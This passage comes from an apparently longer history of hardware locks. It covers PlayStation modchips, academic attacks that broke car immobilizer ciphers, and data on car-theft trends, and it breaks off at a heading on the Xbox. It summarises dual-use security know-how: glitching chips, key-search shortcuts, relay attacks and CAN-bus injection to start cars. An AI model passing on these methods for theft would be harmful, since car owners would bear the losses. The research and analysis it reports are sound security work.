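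Its weakness was between the disc and the controller. The swing in the track was hard to copy, but it encoded the same four letters on every disc for a region. The letters were not secret, and the controller issued no challenge. On the early circuit boards, the decoded letters traveled to the controller as plain data on an exposed wire. A modchip was a small microcontroller soldered to that wire. It sent the four letters itself, so the controller accepted any disc in the drive and the attacker never had to copy the track. Brant's accounting dongle had the same defect, since both checks accepted an answer that never changed.

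Some players ran copied discs without a modchip. The console checked the disc only at startup, so they started it with a licensed disc and then swapped in a copy. Sony added a second check to later boot ROMs, and players responded by swapping discs twice.

### A cheap trade

The first modchips appeared soon after the console, mostly in Asia, and were fairly expensive. Their makers tried to hide the design by sanding the markings off the chips and cutting off some pins, but buyers soon recognized the chip as an ordinary microcontroller from the American company Microchip. A developer known as Old Crow reverse engineered one of the modchips and released the source code for his own version. Others adapted it to cheaper microcontrollers, and some manufacturers produced chips that served only as modchips. Prices fell, according to ConsoleMods, which gives no figures. By 2020, according to Hackaday,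 a person could make a modchip at home for a few dollars.

Fitting a modchip took a few wires and some skill with a soldering iron. Hackaday's *The Long Afterlife of the Console Modchip* (2026) recalls that an engineer in the late 1990s could earn many free pints of beer by doing it. A reader of the article found old delivery notes for blank chips and concluded that he must have done well over 600 installations. These are only recollections, but they are consistent with how little each installation required. Old Crow's code had removed almost all the work of finding a way past the lock, so each console needed only a cheap part and a little labor. The owner could then play copied or imported games for as long as the console lasted.

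Hackaday attributes the early demand for modchips to people who wanted foreign games, and argues that the games' 80-minute discs would not fit on the 74-minute blanks then on sale. Several readers disagree, including one who reports modifying consoles in a college dormitory and burning hundreds of discs for other people without any problem with their size. Piracy was clearly a large part of the trade in at least some places, though its early share is unclear.

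### Sony's countermeasures

Early modchips sent the four letters continuously, which gave Sony a way to detect the chips. On a genuine disc, the letters appear only near the center. A game could read another part of the disc and check whether the controller was still receiving the letters, which would mean the console had a modchip. A reader of Hackaday's article names *Spyro: Year of the Dragon* as a game that disrupted play when it detected a modchip.

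This check detected the modchip rather than the copy, so it could also affect people who had paid for the game and fitted a chip only to play imports. The check was also part of the game's software, so a pirate could try to patch it out before burning the disc. Modchip makers got around it for every game at once with "stealth" chips, which stopped sending the letters when the console no longer needed them. ConsoleMods' *PS1:Playing Game Backups* explains that some used a fixed delay, while better ones tracked which part of the disc the drive was reading.

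Sony also redesigned the hardware, a step toward the built-in gates of later consoles. Starting with the PU-22 circuit board, it moved the decoding from a separate circuit into the large chip that processed the CD's data. The decoded letters now reached the controller mixed with other data that the drive needed, so a modchip could no longer simply override the wire.

It left one exposed connection, which carried the raw tracking signal into the large chip. A modchip could not send plain letters there, because the chip's filter passed only signals close to the swing of a real track. Modders found a suitable carrier signal coming out of the CD processor itself. Their modchips fed this signal back into the tracking circuit and switched it on and off to spell the four letters. This made the laser follow the track less accurately, and later designs reduced the error by injecting the signal only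 when necessary.

One of those later designs, the Mayumi V4, used a signal from the controller to determine when to stop sending. Sony could not change the controller's behavior after a console left the factory, because the controller's code was fixed at manufacture.

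## Car immobilizers and their broken ciphers, 1995 to 2020

Like the PlayStation's disc check, the first car immobilizers were weak because the right answer never changed. In 1995 Texas Instruments began selling key chips that could answer a new challenge each time, and a European Union directive that year required immobilizers in new cars. Between 2005 and 2020, researchers published ways to defeat five of the ciphers in such keys.

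The attacker of a car immobilizer is a thief, and the car's owner wants the lock to work. A dongle's owner could attack it at home for months, but a thief may get only a few seconds near the key and a few minutes at the car. He can still prepare for as long as he likes on other cars, keys and spare parts of the same design.

### Key, reader and engine computer

The token is a transponder, a small chip in the plastic head of the key. It has no battery, so an antenna coil around the ignition lock powers it by radio and carries messages over a few centimeters. *Dismantling DST80-based Immobiliser Systems* (Wouters, Van den Herrewegen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual sequence. An immobilizer unit in the car sends the challenge and checks the response. If the response is correct, the unit authenticates itself to the engine computer, which can then start the engine. If the response is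 wrong, the engine computer blocks the fuel injection and disables the spark plugs, according to *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015). The remote control that unlocks the doors is a separate system with its own battery, although some keys combine the two.

An immobilizer is stronger than a dongle's yes-or-no check because the engine needs the computer that enforces the lock. A cracker can delete a dongle check and keep the rest of the program, but a thief who removes the engine computer also removes the control of fuel and spark. Hot-wiring the ignition fails too, because it supplies electricity without the correct response. The engine also stays disabled until the immobilizer authenticates the key, so an immobilizer unit that freezes before then leaves the car off, whereas freezing Nintendo's lock chip left the console running.

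The weak point is the connection between the immobilizer and the engine computer. In the Kia and Hyundai cars that Wouters and colleagues examined, a small microcontroller turned the engine computer on or off over a serial link, but the team did not test that link's security. Local police told Verdult and colleagues that some cars were disappearing without explanation. The police strongly suspected that thieves were using "car diagnostic" devices that could start a car without a genuine key.

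Published research focused on the exchange between the key and the car. Researchers tried to extract the secret from the key's chip so they could imitate the chip.

### What the key lengths promised

A thief who has recorded a challenge and its response can try possible keys on his own computer until one produces the same response. The car cannot slow this search, because he does not need the car to test a key. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys. The table shows how long trying every key would take at an assumed rate of one million a second.

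| Cipher | Key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| DST40 | 40 bits | 13 days |
| Hitag2 | 48 bits | 9 years |
| KeeLoq | 64 bits | 585,000 years |
| DST80 | 80 bits | 38 billion years |
| Megamos Crypto | 96 bits | 2.5 quadrillion years |

On average the search succeeds halfway through, and faster equipment shortens it in proportion. Researchers recovered 96-bit Megamos keys from real cars in half an hour, so the table is a poor guide to how long real attacks took.

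### DST40 and the short key

Texas Instruments' first Digital Signature Transponders date from 1995 (Wouters, Marin and colleagues, 2019). These chips used a secret cipher, DST40, with a 40-bit key. *Security Analysis of a Cryptographically-Enabled RFID Device* (Bono, Green and colleagues, 2005) showed how to recover that key.

The researchers first had to work out the cipher. They started from a rough diagram in a presentation by a Texas Instruments engineer, but parts of the diagram turned out to be wrong. They loaded keys of their own choosing into an ordinary chip, sent it selected challenges and deduced its internal wiring from the responses, without opening the chip. They knew of no earlier published case of anyone reconstructing a modern cipher this way.

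Finding a particular car's cryptographic key then took two recorded exchanges. A response was only 24 bits long, so about 65,000 of the trillion possible keys would give the right response to any one challenge. A second exchange eliminated nearly all the false matches. The chip could answer both challenges in a quarter of a second. In preliminary tests, the team could query a chip on a keyring in someone's pocket from several inches away.

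A fast PC of the time could test fewer than 200,000 keys a second, so the team used FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can configure for a single task. One board cost less than $200 and tested nearly 16 million keys a second. Sixteen boards, bought for under $3,500, found a key in less than an hour. Texas Instruments sent the team five transponders as a challenge, and the team recovered all five keys in under two hours. They were lucky, because someone had apparently typed those keys in by hand, while the keys in chips in use seemed to be random.

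Finally, the team started their own 2005 Ford Escape with a plain metal copy of its key and a radio that imitated the key's chip. They also bought gasoline by imitating a Speedpass, ExxonMobil's payment tag, which contained the same kind of transponder. Bono and colleagues considered the threat to cars more serious in some respects. The payment network could detect suspicious purchases and disable a tag, but a car checks its key offline and cannot detect a clone.

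The researchers who broke DST40 blamed the length of its key. A much longer key would have defeated their search even though they knew the cipher. DST40 nevertheless stayed in production cars, and in 2019 Wouters, Marin and others reported finding it in certain Tesla and McLaren models.

### KeeLoq and the repeating key

KeeLoq's 64-bit key made the same kind of search impractical. Slides by Eisenbarth and Kasper trace the cipher to South Africa in the mid-1980s. Microchip bought it in 1995, and a description of the cipher appeared on the internet in about 2006.

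The first public analysis followed in February 2007 and required a key's responses to all 4.3 billion possible challenges, which would take about eight years to collect from a real transponder. Indesteege, Keller and colleagues (2008), in *A Practical Attack on KeeLoq*, reduced the number of responses needed to 65,536, which took 65 minutes to collect. The calculation then took 7.8 days on 64 processor cores. They estimated that an attacker who chose the challenges could do the calculation in about two days on computers costing €10,000.

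Their method exploits repetition in the cipher. KeeLoq scrambles a 32-bit number in 528 rounds, which are identical except that each uses one bit of the key. The key has 64 bits and repeats after 64 rounds, so the cipher applies the same 64-round block eight times and then runs 16 more rounds. The attackers guess the 16 key bits used in those last rounds and undo them. They then look for two challenges, A and B, such that one block turns A into B. The results for A and B are then also one block apart, which gives the attackers two pairs of inputs and outputs for a single block. From these they can solve for the block's key bits without dealing with the other seven blocks.

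Attackers can't recognize such a pair in advance, so they try them all. A set of 65,536 random challenges contains about 4.3 billion ordered pairs, each with a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of fitting, so the chance that at least one fits is about 63 percent. The method reduces the work from 2<sup>64</sup> encryptions to about 2<sup>44.5</sup>. At a million encryptions a second, that takes nine or ten months instead of 585,000 years. Adding more rounds of the same kind would not have helped, because the attack works on one block of rounds, however many times the cipher repeats it.

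It is unclear how many cars were vulnerable. Indesteege and colleagues wrote only that several manufacturers "supposedly" used KeeLoq to prevent theft, because no carmaker seemed eager to disclose its cipher. Many KeeLoq devices were remote controls for doors and garages. These remotes send codes but never answer a challenge, so this attack did not work on them.

A team at Ruhr University Bochum attacked those devices with power analysis. In *KeeLoq attack demo that usually works*, Kasper and Paar (2008) report that an attacker with one receiver could extract the manufacturer's master key from it, then clone a remote control after overhearing one or two transmissions. Paar, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2009), in *KeeLoq and Side-Channel Analysis*, say the attack developed over about two years. It was a class break, since the master key worked on other customers' remotes. Indesteege and colleagues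 also found that with one of the two recommended ways of deriving individual keys, a single exposed key revealed the master secret.

### Hitag2 and its careless installation

Hitag2, introduced in 1996, was the most widely used immobilizer transponder by 2012, and at least 34 makes of car used it. Its manufacturer, NXP, advertised "unbreakable security levels". Researchers reconstructed its secret cipher in 2007. Trying every 48-bit key would have taken about four years on a standard PC, or less than two hours on a purpose-built cluster of FPGAs.

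Verdult, Garcia and Balasch (*Gone in 360 Seconds*, 2012) needed only an ordinary laptop and a radio device that cost about $200. They collected 136 partial exchanges from the car in one minute and calculated the cryptographic key in less than five more. They tested their attacks on more than 20 vehicles and started all of them with an imitation key. The six-minute attack did not require access to the owner's key, but a thief would need that key's identification number, because every car they tested responded only to numbers on its own list.

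The attack was possible because each new exchange randomized only 32 of the 48 bits in Hitag2's internal state. The other 16 carried over, so the attackers could combine information from many exchanges. They needed about 2<sup>35</sup> steps, some 8,000 times fewer than trying every key.

Carmakers had weakened the system further. One French car varied only 8 of the 32 bits in its challenges, so it could send just 256 of them. Recent models from a Korean manufacturer used keys with half of their 48 bits fixed. Most cars from one French make left the secret key unprotected, so an attacker could read it from the chip almost instantly. Hitag2 also had a password as a backup defense, but at least half the cars tested used a default or predictable one.

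Verdult and colleagues notified NXP six months before publishing and helped it write a warning to its customers. The researchers said NXP had been encouraging carmakers for years to adopt chips based on AES, a standard cipher that outside experts had examined thoroughly. The industry's reluctance surprised them because a better chip cost at most a dollar more and high-end cars sold for over $50,000. In 2005, Bono and colleagues had suggested two obstacles to switching, the years it takes to develop a new car and the expense of replacing existing keys.

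### Megamos Crypto and the smaller secret inside

Megamos Crypto had the longest key of the five, at 96 bits, and many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo models used it. Verdult and colleagues obtained the secret cipher by decompiling software for a commercial device that programs car keys. They found that the cipher compressed its key into an internal state of only 56 bits, so an attacker could search for that state and then work backward to the key.

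This weakness affected every car with the chip, and an attacker needed to overhear only two exchanges to exploit it. Verdult and colleagues estimated that the attack would take less than two days on a machine with 120 FPGAs. They also designed a faster version that used a 12-terabyte table, but considered it difficult to run on ordinary consumer hardware.

Their second attack was more practical. Many of the chips were unlocked or had a publicly known default PIN, so anyone nearby could overwrite the secret key. The chip stored that key in six 16-bit pieces and accepted a new value for one piece at a time, which let an attacker work out each piece separately. Six searches of 65,536 values take fewer than 400,000 tries, compared with about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> for the whole key. An improved version needed about half as many tries. It took 30 minutes with access to both the car and the key, and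 the researchers used it to start several vehicles.

The keys the researchers recovered led to a third attack. Many of the keys began with 32 zero bits, which the researchers suspected was because carmakers wanted compatibility with older systems. With a large table prepared in advance, a laptop could find such a key in a few minutes, even if the chip was properly locked.

### Two years under injunction

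The researchers told the chip's manufacturer about these flaws in November 2012 and planned to present them at the USENIX Security conference in August 2013. On June 25, 2013, the High Court in London issued an interim injunction barring the researchers, their universities and anyone who assisted them from publishing the technical contents of their paper. Volkswagen was the carmaker behind the case, according to Bitdefender's *Silenced for two years by Volkswagen, car hackers reveal their paper*.

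Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2013) posted a notice with a cryptographic hash of the withheld paper. The hash, a short string calculated from the paper's text, would let them prove later that they had already written the paper, without revealing its contents in the meantime. At the conference, Verdult could discuss only the background and related work. The three authors presented the full paper on August 12, 2015.

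The delay may have helped manufacturers. The researchers understood that measures had been taken against the attacks on unlocked chips and weak keys. But the injunction could not change the cipher in cars already on the road, and fixing the 56-bit state required a new design. The injunction also did nothing about the key-programming software from which the researchers had obtained the cipher, and a thief with the same skills could have used that software too.

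The order bound the researchers but not car thieves, and for those two years it also kept a defense from owners. The withheld paper explained that owners could block the 30-minute attack themselves by locking the key chip's memory with a suitable radio device.

### DST80 and keys that were not random

Texas Instruments released DST80 in 2008 to prevent the kind of key search that had defeated DST40. The company doubled the key length to 80 bits and again kept the cipher secret. In 2020, Wouters and colleagues produced the first public analysis of the systems that used DST80.

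The researchers recovered the cipher from the car's side of the system. Aamir reports in *Immobilizer security flaw leaves millions of Toyota, Hyundai, and Kia cars vulnerable* that they bought immobilizer units on eBay. Kia and Hyundai used the same unit. Its microcontroller had a read-out protection feature, but the manufacturer had not turned it on, so the researchers could copy the program.

The Toyota unit took more work because its microcontroller had no command for reading its memory. The team used voltage glitching, cutting the chip's supply voltage to zero for 100 nanoseconds while it was checking a request to change its security settings. The chip then accepted a change it should have rejected, which let the researchers load a small program that output the rest of the memory. Reading all of the memory took one successful glitch on each of two identical units. The best earlier attack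 on this type of chip had required 15,000 successful glitches.

The program contained the DST80 cipher, which resembled DST40. The researchers found no mathematical shortcut to a random 80-bit key, but they didn't need one for these cars because the manufacturers had not used random keys.

A DST80 key is ten bytes long. In the four Kia and Hyundai cars the team examined, four of those bytes were always the same, and three others could be calculated from the remaining three. An attacker therefore has to search only 2<sup>24</sup> keys, or about 17 million, instead of 2<sup>80</sup>. At a million tries a second, the search takes 17 seconds rather than 38 billion years. The attacker needs only one challenge and its response, which he can get from brief access to the owner's key.

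Toyota's cars calculated each key from the transponder's serial number and two other values, all of which anyone could read from the transponder by radio. The calculation also used three secret constants, but these were identical in every Toyota unit the team analyzed. Anyone who knew the constants needed only a few operations, not a search, to calculate the key to any car that used the scheme.

Deriving keys from serial numbers can be reasonable, as in the parking-garage systems described earlier, where the master key stays with the garage. Toyota put the equivalent secret in every car, so anyone who bought a used immobilizer unit and managed to read the secret had a class break. The glitching required expertise and special equipment, but it didn't have to be repeated for each stolen car. Wouters and colleagues withheld the constants at the manufacturers' request, which makes the attack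 harder to copy, although another team could extract them from the same parts.

They suspect that manufacturers chose such schemes to make it easy to add keys. On certain Toyotas, the owner can register a new key by inserting it in the ignition and performing a set sequence of actions. This works because the car can calculate the secret in any new transponder without contacting Toyota.

Toyota said the flaw affected older models and posed a low risk, because a thief needed access to the physical key and a highly specialized device. The researchers disagreed, and Aamir notes that the radio device was an inexpensive Proxmark, the same type Verdult and colleagues had used on Hitag2. The thief would still have to get into the car and turn the ignition lock, perhaps with a screwdriver. Flavio Garcia, one of the researchers, described the result as "downgrading the security to what it was in the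 '80s". Hyundai said it had not sold the affected models in the United States.

### Tesla's second fob

Tesla had a different problem with DST80. Its earlier Model S fobs used DST40, and Wouters, Marin and others found an attack on them, which they published in 2019. Tesla had already responded by introducing a DST80 fob for cars built from June 2018. For compatibility, the new chip could still switch to the old 40-bit mode, in which it used only half of its key, and Tesla had left the relevant settings unlocked.

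An attacker could therefore find one half, replace it with a known value, return the chip to 80-bit mode and find the other half. The two searches of 2<sup>40</sup> keys total 2<sup>41</sup>, which takes 25 days at a million tries a second, compared with 38 billion years for a single search of 2<sup>80</sup>. With two precomputed tables of 5.4 terabytes each, the researchers could recover the key in seconds. Wouters notes in his slides that the attacker had to get close to the fob, which made the attack harder than the one on Tesla's earlier fob.

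Because the settings were unlocked, a vandal could also have overwritten the secret in a fob and then permanently locked its memory, so that even a dealer could not repair the fob.

Tesla fixed the flaw within a few months of being told. It sent cars a software update that let owners correct the settings on their fobs, and it switched cars in production to another new fob. This made Tesla's lock a renewable gate in practice. The repair was fairly simple because the keys were sound and only the settings were wrong.

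A correctly configured DST80 chip can still be cloned. Wouters and colleagues also measured the power consumption of such chips as they loaded their keys. They trained a machine-learning model on five chips and tested it on a sixth. Ten measurements reduced the search from 2<sup>80</sup> keys to about 2<sup>40</sup>, or 13 days at a million tries a second. This laboratory attack required wiring the chip to measuring equipment, so a thief would need the fob for more than a moment.

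### Why a longer key was not enough

DST40's key was short enough to find by trying every possibility, so lengthening it was the right remedy. A longer key would have done little for KeeLoq or Megamos Crypto. Their keys were already longer than DST40's, and researchers recovered them by exploiting faults in the ciphers' design. Outside experts should have examined those ciphers before manufacturers put them into millions of car keys.

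Researchers usually found serious faults in a secret cipher soon after they learned how it worked. Verdult and colleagues observe that the first attack often follows within weeks, though KeeLoq's took roughly a year after the leak. Secrecy had delayed these discoveries until the chips were in cars, where replacing them was expensive. Secret ciphers are not always weak, however, and DST80 survived its first public examination better than the others did.

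Toyota calculated its keys from readable numbers and shared constants, so an attacker who extracted the constants could have calculated the keys even if the design had used longer keys or a well-tested cipher such as AES. Wouters and colleagues recommend using secure diagnostic equipment to pair each new key with the car, which would remove the need for a predictable formula. They acknowledge that this is a bigger job for a manufacturer than correcting a fob's settings. For cars already sold, it would probably require new software in the immobilizer and new secrets in the owners' keys.

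## Whether immobilizers reduced car theft, 1998 to 2026

By 2020 researchers had defeated five immobilizer ciphers, but few car thieves know cryptography. If breaking the ciphers had made immobilizers useless, the theft rate for cars with them would have risen to match that of cars without them as the attacks became public. Theft records from the Netherlands and the United States provide a partial test of whether this happened.

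### The European mandate

The European Union's 1995 immobilizer directive applied to all new passenger cars from October 1998. Carmakers began installing immobilizers earlier, and in the Netherlands the share of new cars with one rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998. Few owners of older cars added one, so for years cars of the same model were on the road both with and without immobilizers.

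The economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard compared the two groups in *The engine immobiliser* (2016). Their working paper, *The Engine Immobilizer* (2013), describes the data. They used the Dutch vehicle registry's record of every car stolen from 1995 to 2008. They chose 24 models, from the Suzuki Alto to the BMW 5-series, that were on sale both before and after the immobilizer became standard. They left out models whose makers had added it during a major redesign, because the redesign could also have changed the theft rate.

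Cars with immobilizers were newer on average, and theft risk varies with a car's age, so a simple comparison would have mixed the effect of age with that of the immobilizer. The economists adjusted for each car's model, age and year of manufacture, and for the calendar year. They could still isolate the immobilizer's effect because it became standard in 1995 on some models and as late as 1998 on others.

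Before those adjustments, thieves took 3.89 of every 1,000 unprotected cars per year and 1.87 of every 1,000 protected ones. Part of the gap arose because thieves who could no longer steal new cars stole old ones instead. This displacement added thefts to the comparison group, which made immobilizers look more effective than they were. To account for it, the economists also measured theft of unprotected cars before any protected car of the same model was on sale. They concluded that immobilizers reduced car theft by 40 percent after accounting for displacement.

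The working paper had reported a net fall of 46 percent because it read a logarithmic estimate directly as a percentage. The correct conversion gives 37 percent, close to the published figure. The same conversion gives an imprecise estimate that the theft rate of older cars rose by about 30 percent when protected versions appeared. The economists found no sign that thieves had switched to motorcycles, because motorcycle theft was also falling.

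An immobilizer cost about €50, and carmakers had to fit 34 of them to prevent one theft, so preventing a theft cost about €1,700. The working paper cites estimates that a vehicle theft costs society between €5,000 and €12,000. The rule was therefore worth its cost, even though thieves would never have targeted most of the cars.

The effect also lasted, with cars built up to ten years after the immobilizer became standard about as well protected as the earliest ones. Bono and colleagues published their attack on DST40 in 2005, during the study period. But the study's data do not record which cipher each car used, and they end before the attacks on Hitag2 and Megamos Crypto. They therefore show that immobilizers worked for a decade, but not whether publishing an attack weakened them.

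### A crude lock that worked

Dutch car theft fell by 85 percent between 1995 and 2008. In *The great American car crime decline*, the criminologist Graham Farrell (2025) attributes the whole fall to immobilizers. He argues that the study missed the effect of immobilizers fitted before 1995 and measured displacement in years when unprotected cars were still easy to find. He also objects that it left out luxury and sports cars, which thieves often took. Including them might have lowered the estimated effect, however, because the working paper found the smallest effect on the most expensive cars in its sample.

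Farrell's American evidence is stronger. In 1986 General Motors began fitting an immobilizer called PASS-Key to the models that thieves stole most often. Farrell compared these cars with similar American models without one, using government records of 141,385 thefts. Between 1983 and 1988, thieves stole an average of 9.5 of every 1,000 new cars in the General Motors group each year. Between 1992 and 1995 they stole 2.1, a fall of 78 percent. The rate for the other group hardly changed, from 4.5 to 4.3.

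With PASS-Key, a computer in the car read a code from a capsule in the key and compared it with a stored one. The correct code never changed, which made this the weakest design by the standards of dongles. General Motors later replaced it after people found weaknesses. PASS-Key still stopped most thefts of new cars, probably because a thief in a parking lot had little time and no suitable equipment.

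The two groups contained different car models, and the records cover only cars stolen in the year they were made. Even with those limits, the contrast is too large to dismiss. But one early comparison cannot establish Farrell's broader claim that immobilizers caused the entire 80 percent fall in American vehicle theft between 1990 and 2020. The British Home Office attributed only about half of the fall in England and Wales to immobilizers. Farrell replies that the Home Office dated the introduction of immobilizers several years too late.

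### Hyundai and Kia cars without immobilizers

The United States never required immobilizers. A 1984 law encouraged them by letting carmakers skip marking parts with identification numbers if they fitted an effective antitheft device. Most manufacturers eventually made immobilizers standard, but Hyundai and Kia were slow to do so. Immobilizers were standard on 26 percent of the two companies' 2015 model lines, compared with 96 percent for all other makes, according to *Hyundai and Kia theft losses* (2021) by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyzes American insurers' claims.

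HLDI measures theft claims per 1,000 vehicle years, where one vehicle year means one car insured for a year. Its later bulletin, *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), follows cars from model years 2011 to 2022. The average rate for all makes stayed below three in every month from January 2019 to December 2024. The rate for Hyundai and Kia was close to that average before 2020 and began rising in mid-2020. Videos showing how to steal the cars began to spread on social media in 2021. The rate for the cars that the companies identified as vulnerable at times exceeded 37.

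KTVZ's *After a rash of stolen cars, Hyundai and Kia's new anti-theft software* reports that thefts of the two makes rose more than 1,000 percent between early 2020 and the first half of 2023. The vulnerable cars had been just as easy to steal in 2019, but thefts rose once large numbers of people learned the method, which was simple enough to pick up from a video. In terms of the cost test, a new thief no longer had to find the break himself, and each further car took only a little time.

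Attacks on immobilizer ciphers were also public, on Hitag2 since 2012 and on Megamos Crypto since 2015, but neither led to a comparable wave of theft across the American market. The attacks required radio equipment, some technical skill and often access to the owner's key. These requirements evidently mattered to the people who were stealing Hyundais, though they would not have hindered a laboratory.

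The comparison cannot show how many thefts an immobilizer would have prevented. The videos directed thieves to two brands, and some of those thieves might not have stolen any other car. HLDI's main measure also includes theft of parts and belongings, which an immobilizer does not prevent, but its separate estimate of claims for whole stolen vehicles rose and fell similarly.

### What the software fix achieved

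In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering a free software upgrade for many of the vulnerable cars. An upgraded car will not start without a key in the ignition if the driver has locked the doors with the remote control. The upgrade could not add a cryptographic chip to the key, so it was a simpler lock than a normal immobilizer. Each car also got a window sticker to warn thieves.

HLDI compared upgraded cars with eligible cars without the upgrade, adjusting for factors including model, location, and the driver's age and sex. Upgraded cars had 46 percent fewer theft claims and 52 percent fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle. They also had 50 percent more vandalism claims, perhaps because thieves broke a window and forced the steering column before discovering that the car would not start.

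Owners who took the trouble to get the upgrade may also park more carefully, which would make the software look more effective in these figures than it was. The comparison would also exaggerate the software's effect if thieves moved on to cars without it. It would understate the effect if thieves gave up on both brands, which HLDI suspects happened in late 2024. Theft of cars without the upgrade was also falling then, and the estimated benefit had fallen from the 53 percent that HLDI (2024) reported earlier.

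The software fix spread slowly, reaching 41 percent of Hyundai's eligible cars by December 2024. KTVZ notes that some vulnerable models lacked the hardware to run it. By that December, claims for the eligible cars had fallen by about 70 percent from their mid-2023 peak, but at 10 or 11 per 1,000 vehicle years they were still well above the national average.

National counts show the same decline. The National Insurance Crime Bureau (NICB), an American insurers' organization, recorded about 1.02 million vehicle thefts in 2023, according to News 12's *AAA* (2026). NICB's *Partnerships in Theft Prevention Drive Continued Declines in U.S. Stolen Vehicles* (2026) gives the totals for 2024 and 2025, and Insurance Journal (2026) reports the share that were Hyundais and Kias. The last column of the table shows the number of Hyundais and Kias stolen, calculated by multiplying the total by that share.

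| Year | US vehicle thefts | Hyundai and Kia share | Hyundai and Kia thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,020,729 | 21% | about 214,000 |
| 2024 | 850,708 | 16% | about 136,000 |
| 2025 | 659,880 | 14% | about 92,000 |

Thefts of Hyundais and Kias fell by about 57 percent in two years, while thefts of all other makes fell by about 30 percent. The software can explain part of the difference, but other causes were also reducing theft nationwide. NICB credits police work, public awareness and tougher penalties, among others. The decline continued in 2026. CollisionWeek's *Vehicle Thefts Fall 21% in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports 268,415 thefts in those six months, with decreases in all 50 states.

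### Ways round the cipher

Thieves who steal cars to sell them can take time to prepare. In the first years after immobilizers appeared, they usually stole the key, often from a showroom, a coat in a restaurant or the owner's home, or hauled the car away on a truck. According to van Ours and Vollaard, it took them about ten years to find a way to reprogram the car electronically so that it started without the original key.

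Keyless entry gave thieves another way to steal newer cars. An older transponder works over only a few centimeters, but a keyless car can recognize a key in the driver's pocket. That made relay attacks practical, even when the key was indoors.

Some owners began keeping their keys in metal boxes that block radio signals, and some carmakers supplied keys that stop responding to those signals after lying still for a few minutes. Ken Tindell explains in *CAN Injection* (2023) that thieves then looked for a way to bypass the whole keyless system.

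The legitimate procedure for adding keys is another weak point. Owners lose keys, so dealers need a way to make the car accept a new one, usually with a diagnostic tool. A thief with a similar tool can enroll his own key, which the car will then accept like the owner's. A better cipher does not prevent this, because the thief's key holds a valid secret. Police told Verdult and colleagues that thieves seemed to be starting cars with diagnostic devices, and they may have been using this method.

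Schneier's *Hacking Automobile Keyless Entry Systems* reproduces an account of a car-theft gang caught by police in Europe. The thieves used a tool marketed as diagnostic equipment to replace the original software in cars from two French manufacturers, which let them open the doors and start the engine without the key. Police arrested 31 people, including the tool's software developers.

Tindell investigated a third method after thieves took a Toyota RAV4 belonging to Ian Tabor, a security researcher. A car's computers exchange messages over an internal network called a CAN bus. On a traditional CAN bus, a computer cannot verify where a message came from. Thieves connect a device to the wiring and send the message that normally follows a successful key check, and the car responds as if the check had succeeded. A PlayStation modchip used the same trick by sending four letters to the console's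 disc controller.

Tindell stresses in *The CAN injection attack* that the problem is not limited to Toyota, because sellers on the dark web advertise devices for many makes. The Drive's *Shadetree Hackers Are Stealing Cars by Injecting Code Into Headlight Wiring* reports prices of up to $5,400. At the top price, a gang that steals ten cars with one device pays $540 per car, which is little if each car sells for many thousands of dollars, but someone who steals a car just to get home is unlikely to buy a device.

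### Closing the gaps

Measuring the distance to the key is a direct remedy for relay attacks. Radio waves travel about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond, so a key 30 meters away adds 200 nanoseconds to the round trip, and a relay can only make the delay longer. To tell a key beside the door from one a few meters away, the car has to time the reply to within about ten nanoseconds. Ultra-wideband radio can do this because its pulses are very short. The timing has to be part of the cryptographic exchange, or a thief could make the key seem closer by sending a forged reply early. Measuring distance doesn't stop thieves who enroll a new key or inject messages.

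Carmakers can prevent injection by authenticating the internal messages. The sending computer attaches a short code calculated from the message, a counter and a secret key, and the receiver ignores any message whose code is wrong. The counter keeps a thief from replaying a recorded message. Authentication is difficult to add to existing cars because every computer that sends or receives these messages needs new software and a secret key. Repair shops also need a way to give a replacement computer its secret key, and thieves may try to misuse that procedure as they misused the one for adding car keys.

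Governments can also outlaw possession of theft devices, so that police can act before anyone uses them to steal a car. But locksmiths and repair shops need similar tools, and the European gang's tool passed as one of these. In July 2026 NICB was still asking for "modernized laws for emerging high-tech thefts" in the United States. Canada's 2024 national plan included tougher penalties, more shipping container inspections and better intelligence sharing.

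### Casual thieves and organized ones

Immobilizers deterred casual thieves more than well-equipped ones. Converted to percentages, the estimates in the Dutch working paper amount to a fall in theft of about half for the two cheapest classes of car and a little under 30 percent for the next two. For executive cars, such as the Mercedes E-class, the fall was about 15 percent, too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Executive cars had been at the greatest risk, with a theft rate about four times that of the smallest cars.

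Police investigators told the economists that people who wanted a joyride or a trip home usually took cheap cars from the street, while professionals stole cars for resale or parts. The economists add that the true difference between cheap and expensive cars may be smaller, since more of the expensive ones probably had an immobilizer before immobilizers became standard.

British records separate the two kinds of theft more directly. According to Farrell, temporary theft, where the thief uses the car and then abandons it, largely disappeared in England and Wales as immobilizers spread, while permanent theft did not. He also cites a review of 16 studies from several countries, 15 of which found that immobilizers had reduced theft. The reductions were mostly larger for cars that owners later recovered.

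Canada required immobilizers in new cars from 2007, and recorded car theft fell by 57 percent between 2003 and 2013. Theft then rose sharply in 2021. In Global News' *Auto theft trending toward 'pre-crisis levels' across Canada* (2026), Bryan Gast of Équité Association, an anti-fraud group, blames the rise on a pandemic shortage of new vehicles that encouraged organized crime to steal cars for buyers around the world.

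Canadians reported almost 47,000 stolen vehicles in 2025, and more than a third of them were never recovered. Reported thefts fell by another 10 percent in the first half of 2026, to 20,759, but Gast says that thieves still take luxury vehicles and that the profits still fund organized crime.

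## Xbox, Xbox 360 and PlayStation 3, 2001 to 2011

Microsoft's first console, the Xbox, released in late 2001, was close to an ordinary PC, with an Intel processor, a hard disk and a simplified version of Windows. Microsoft subsidized the hardware and made its money on games, so it lost money on owners who played copied games or bought the console as a cheap Linux computer. Modchips had defeated a check on the original PlayStation by overriding one exposed wire. Over the next decade, Microsoft and Sony moved their checks toward the processor, and attackers looked for anything that remained outside it.

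### A key that crossed the circuit board

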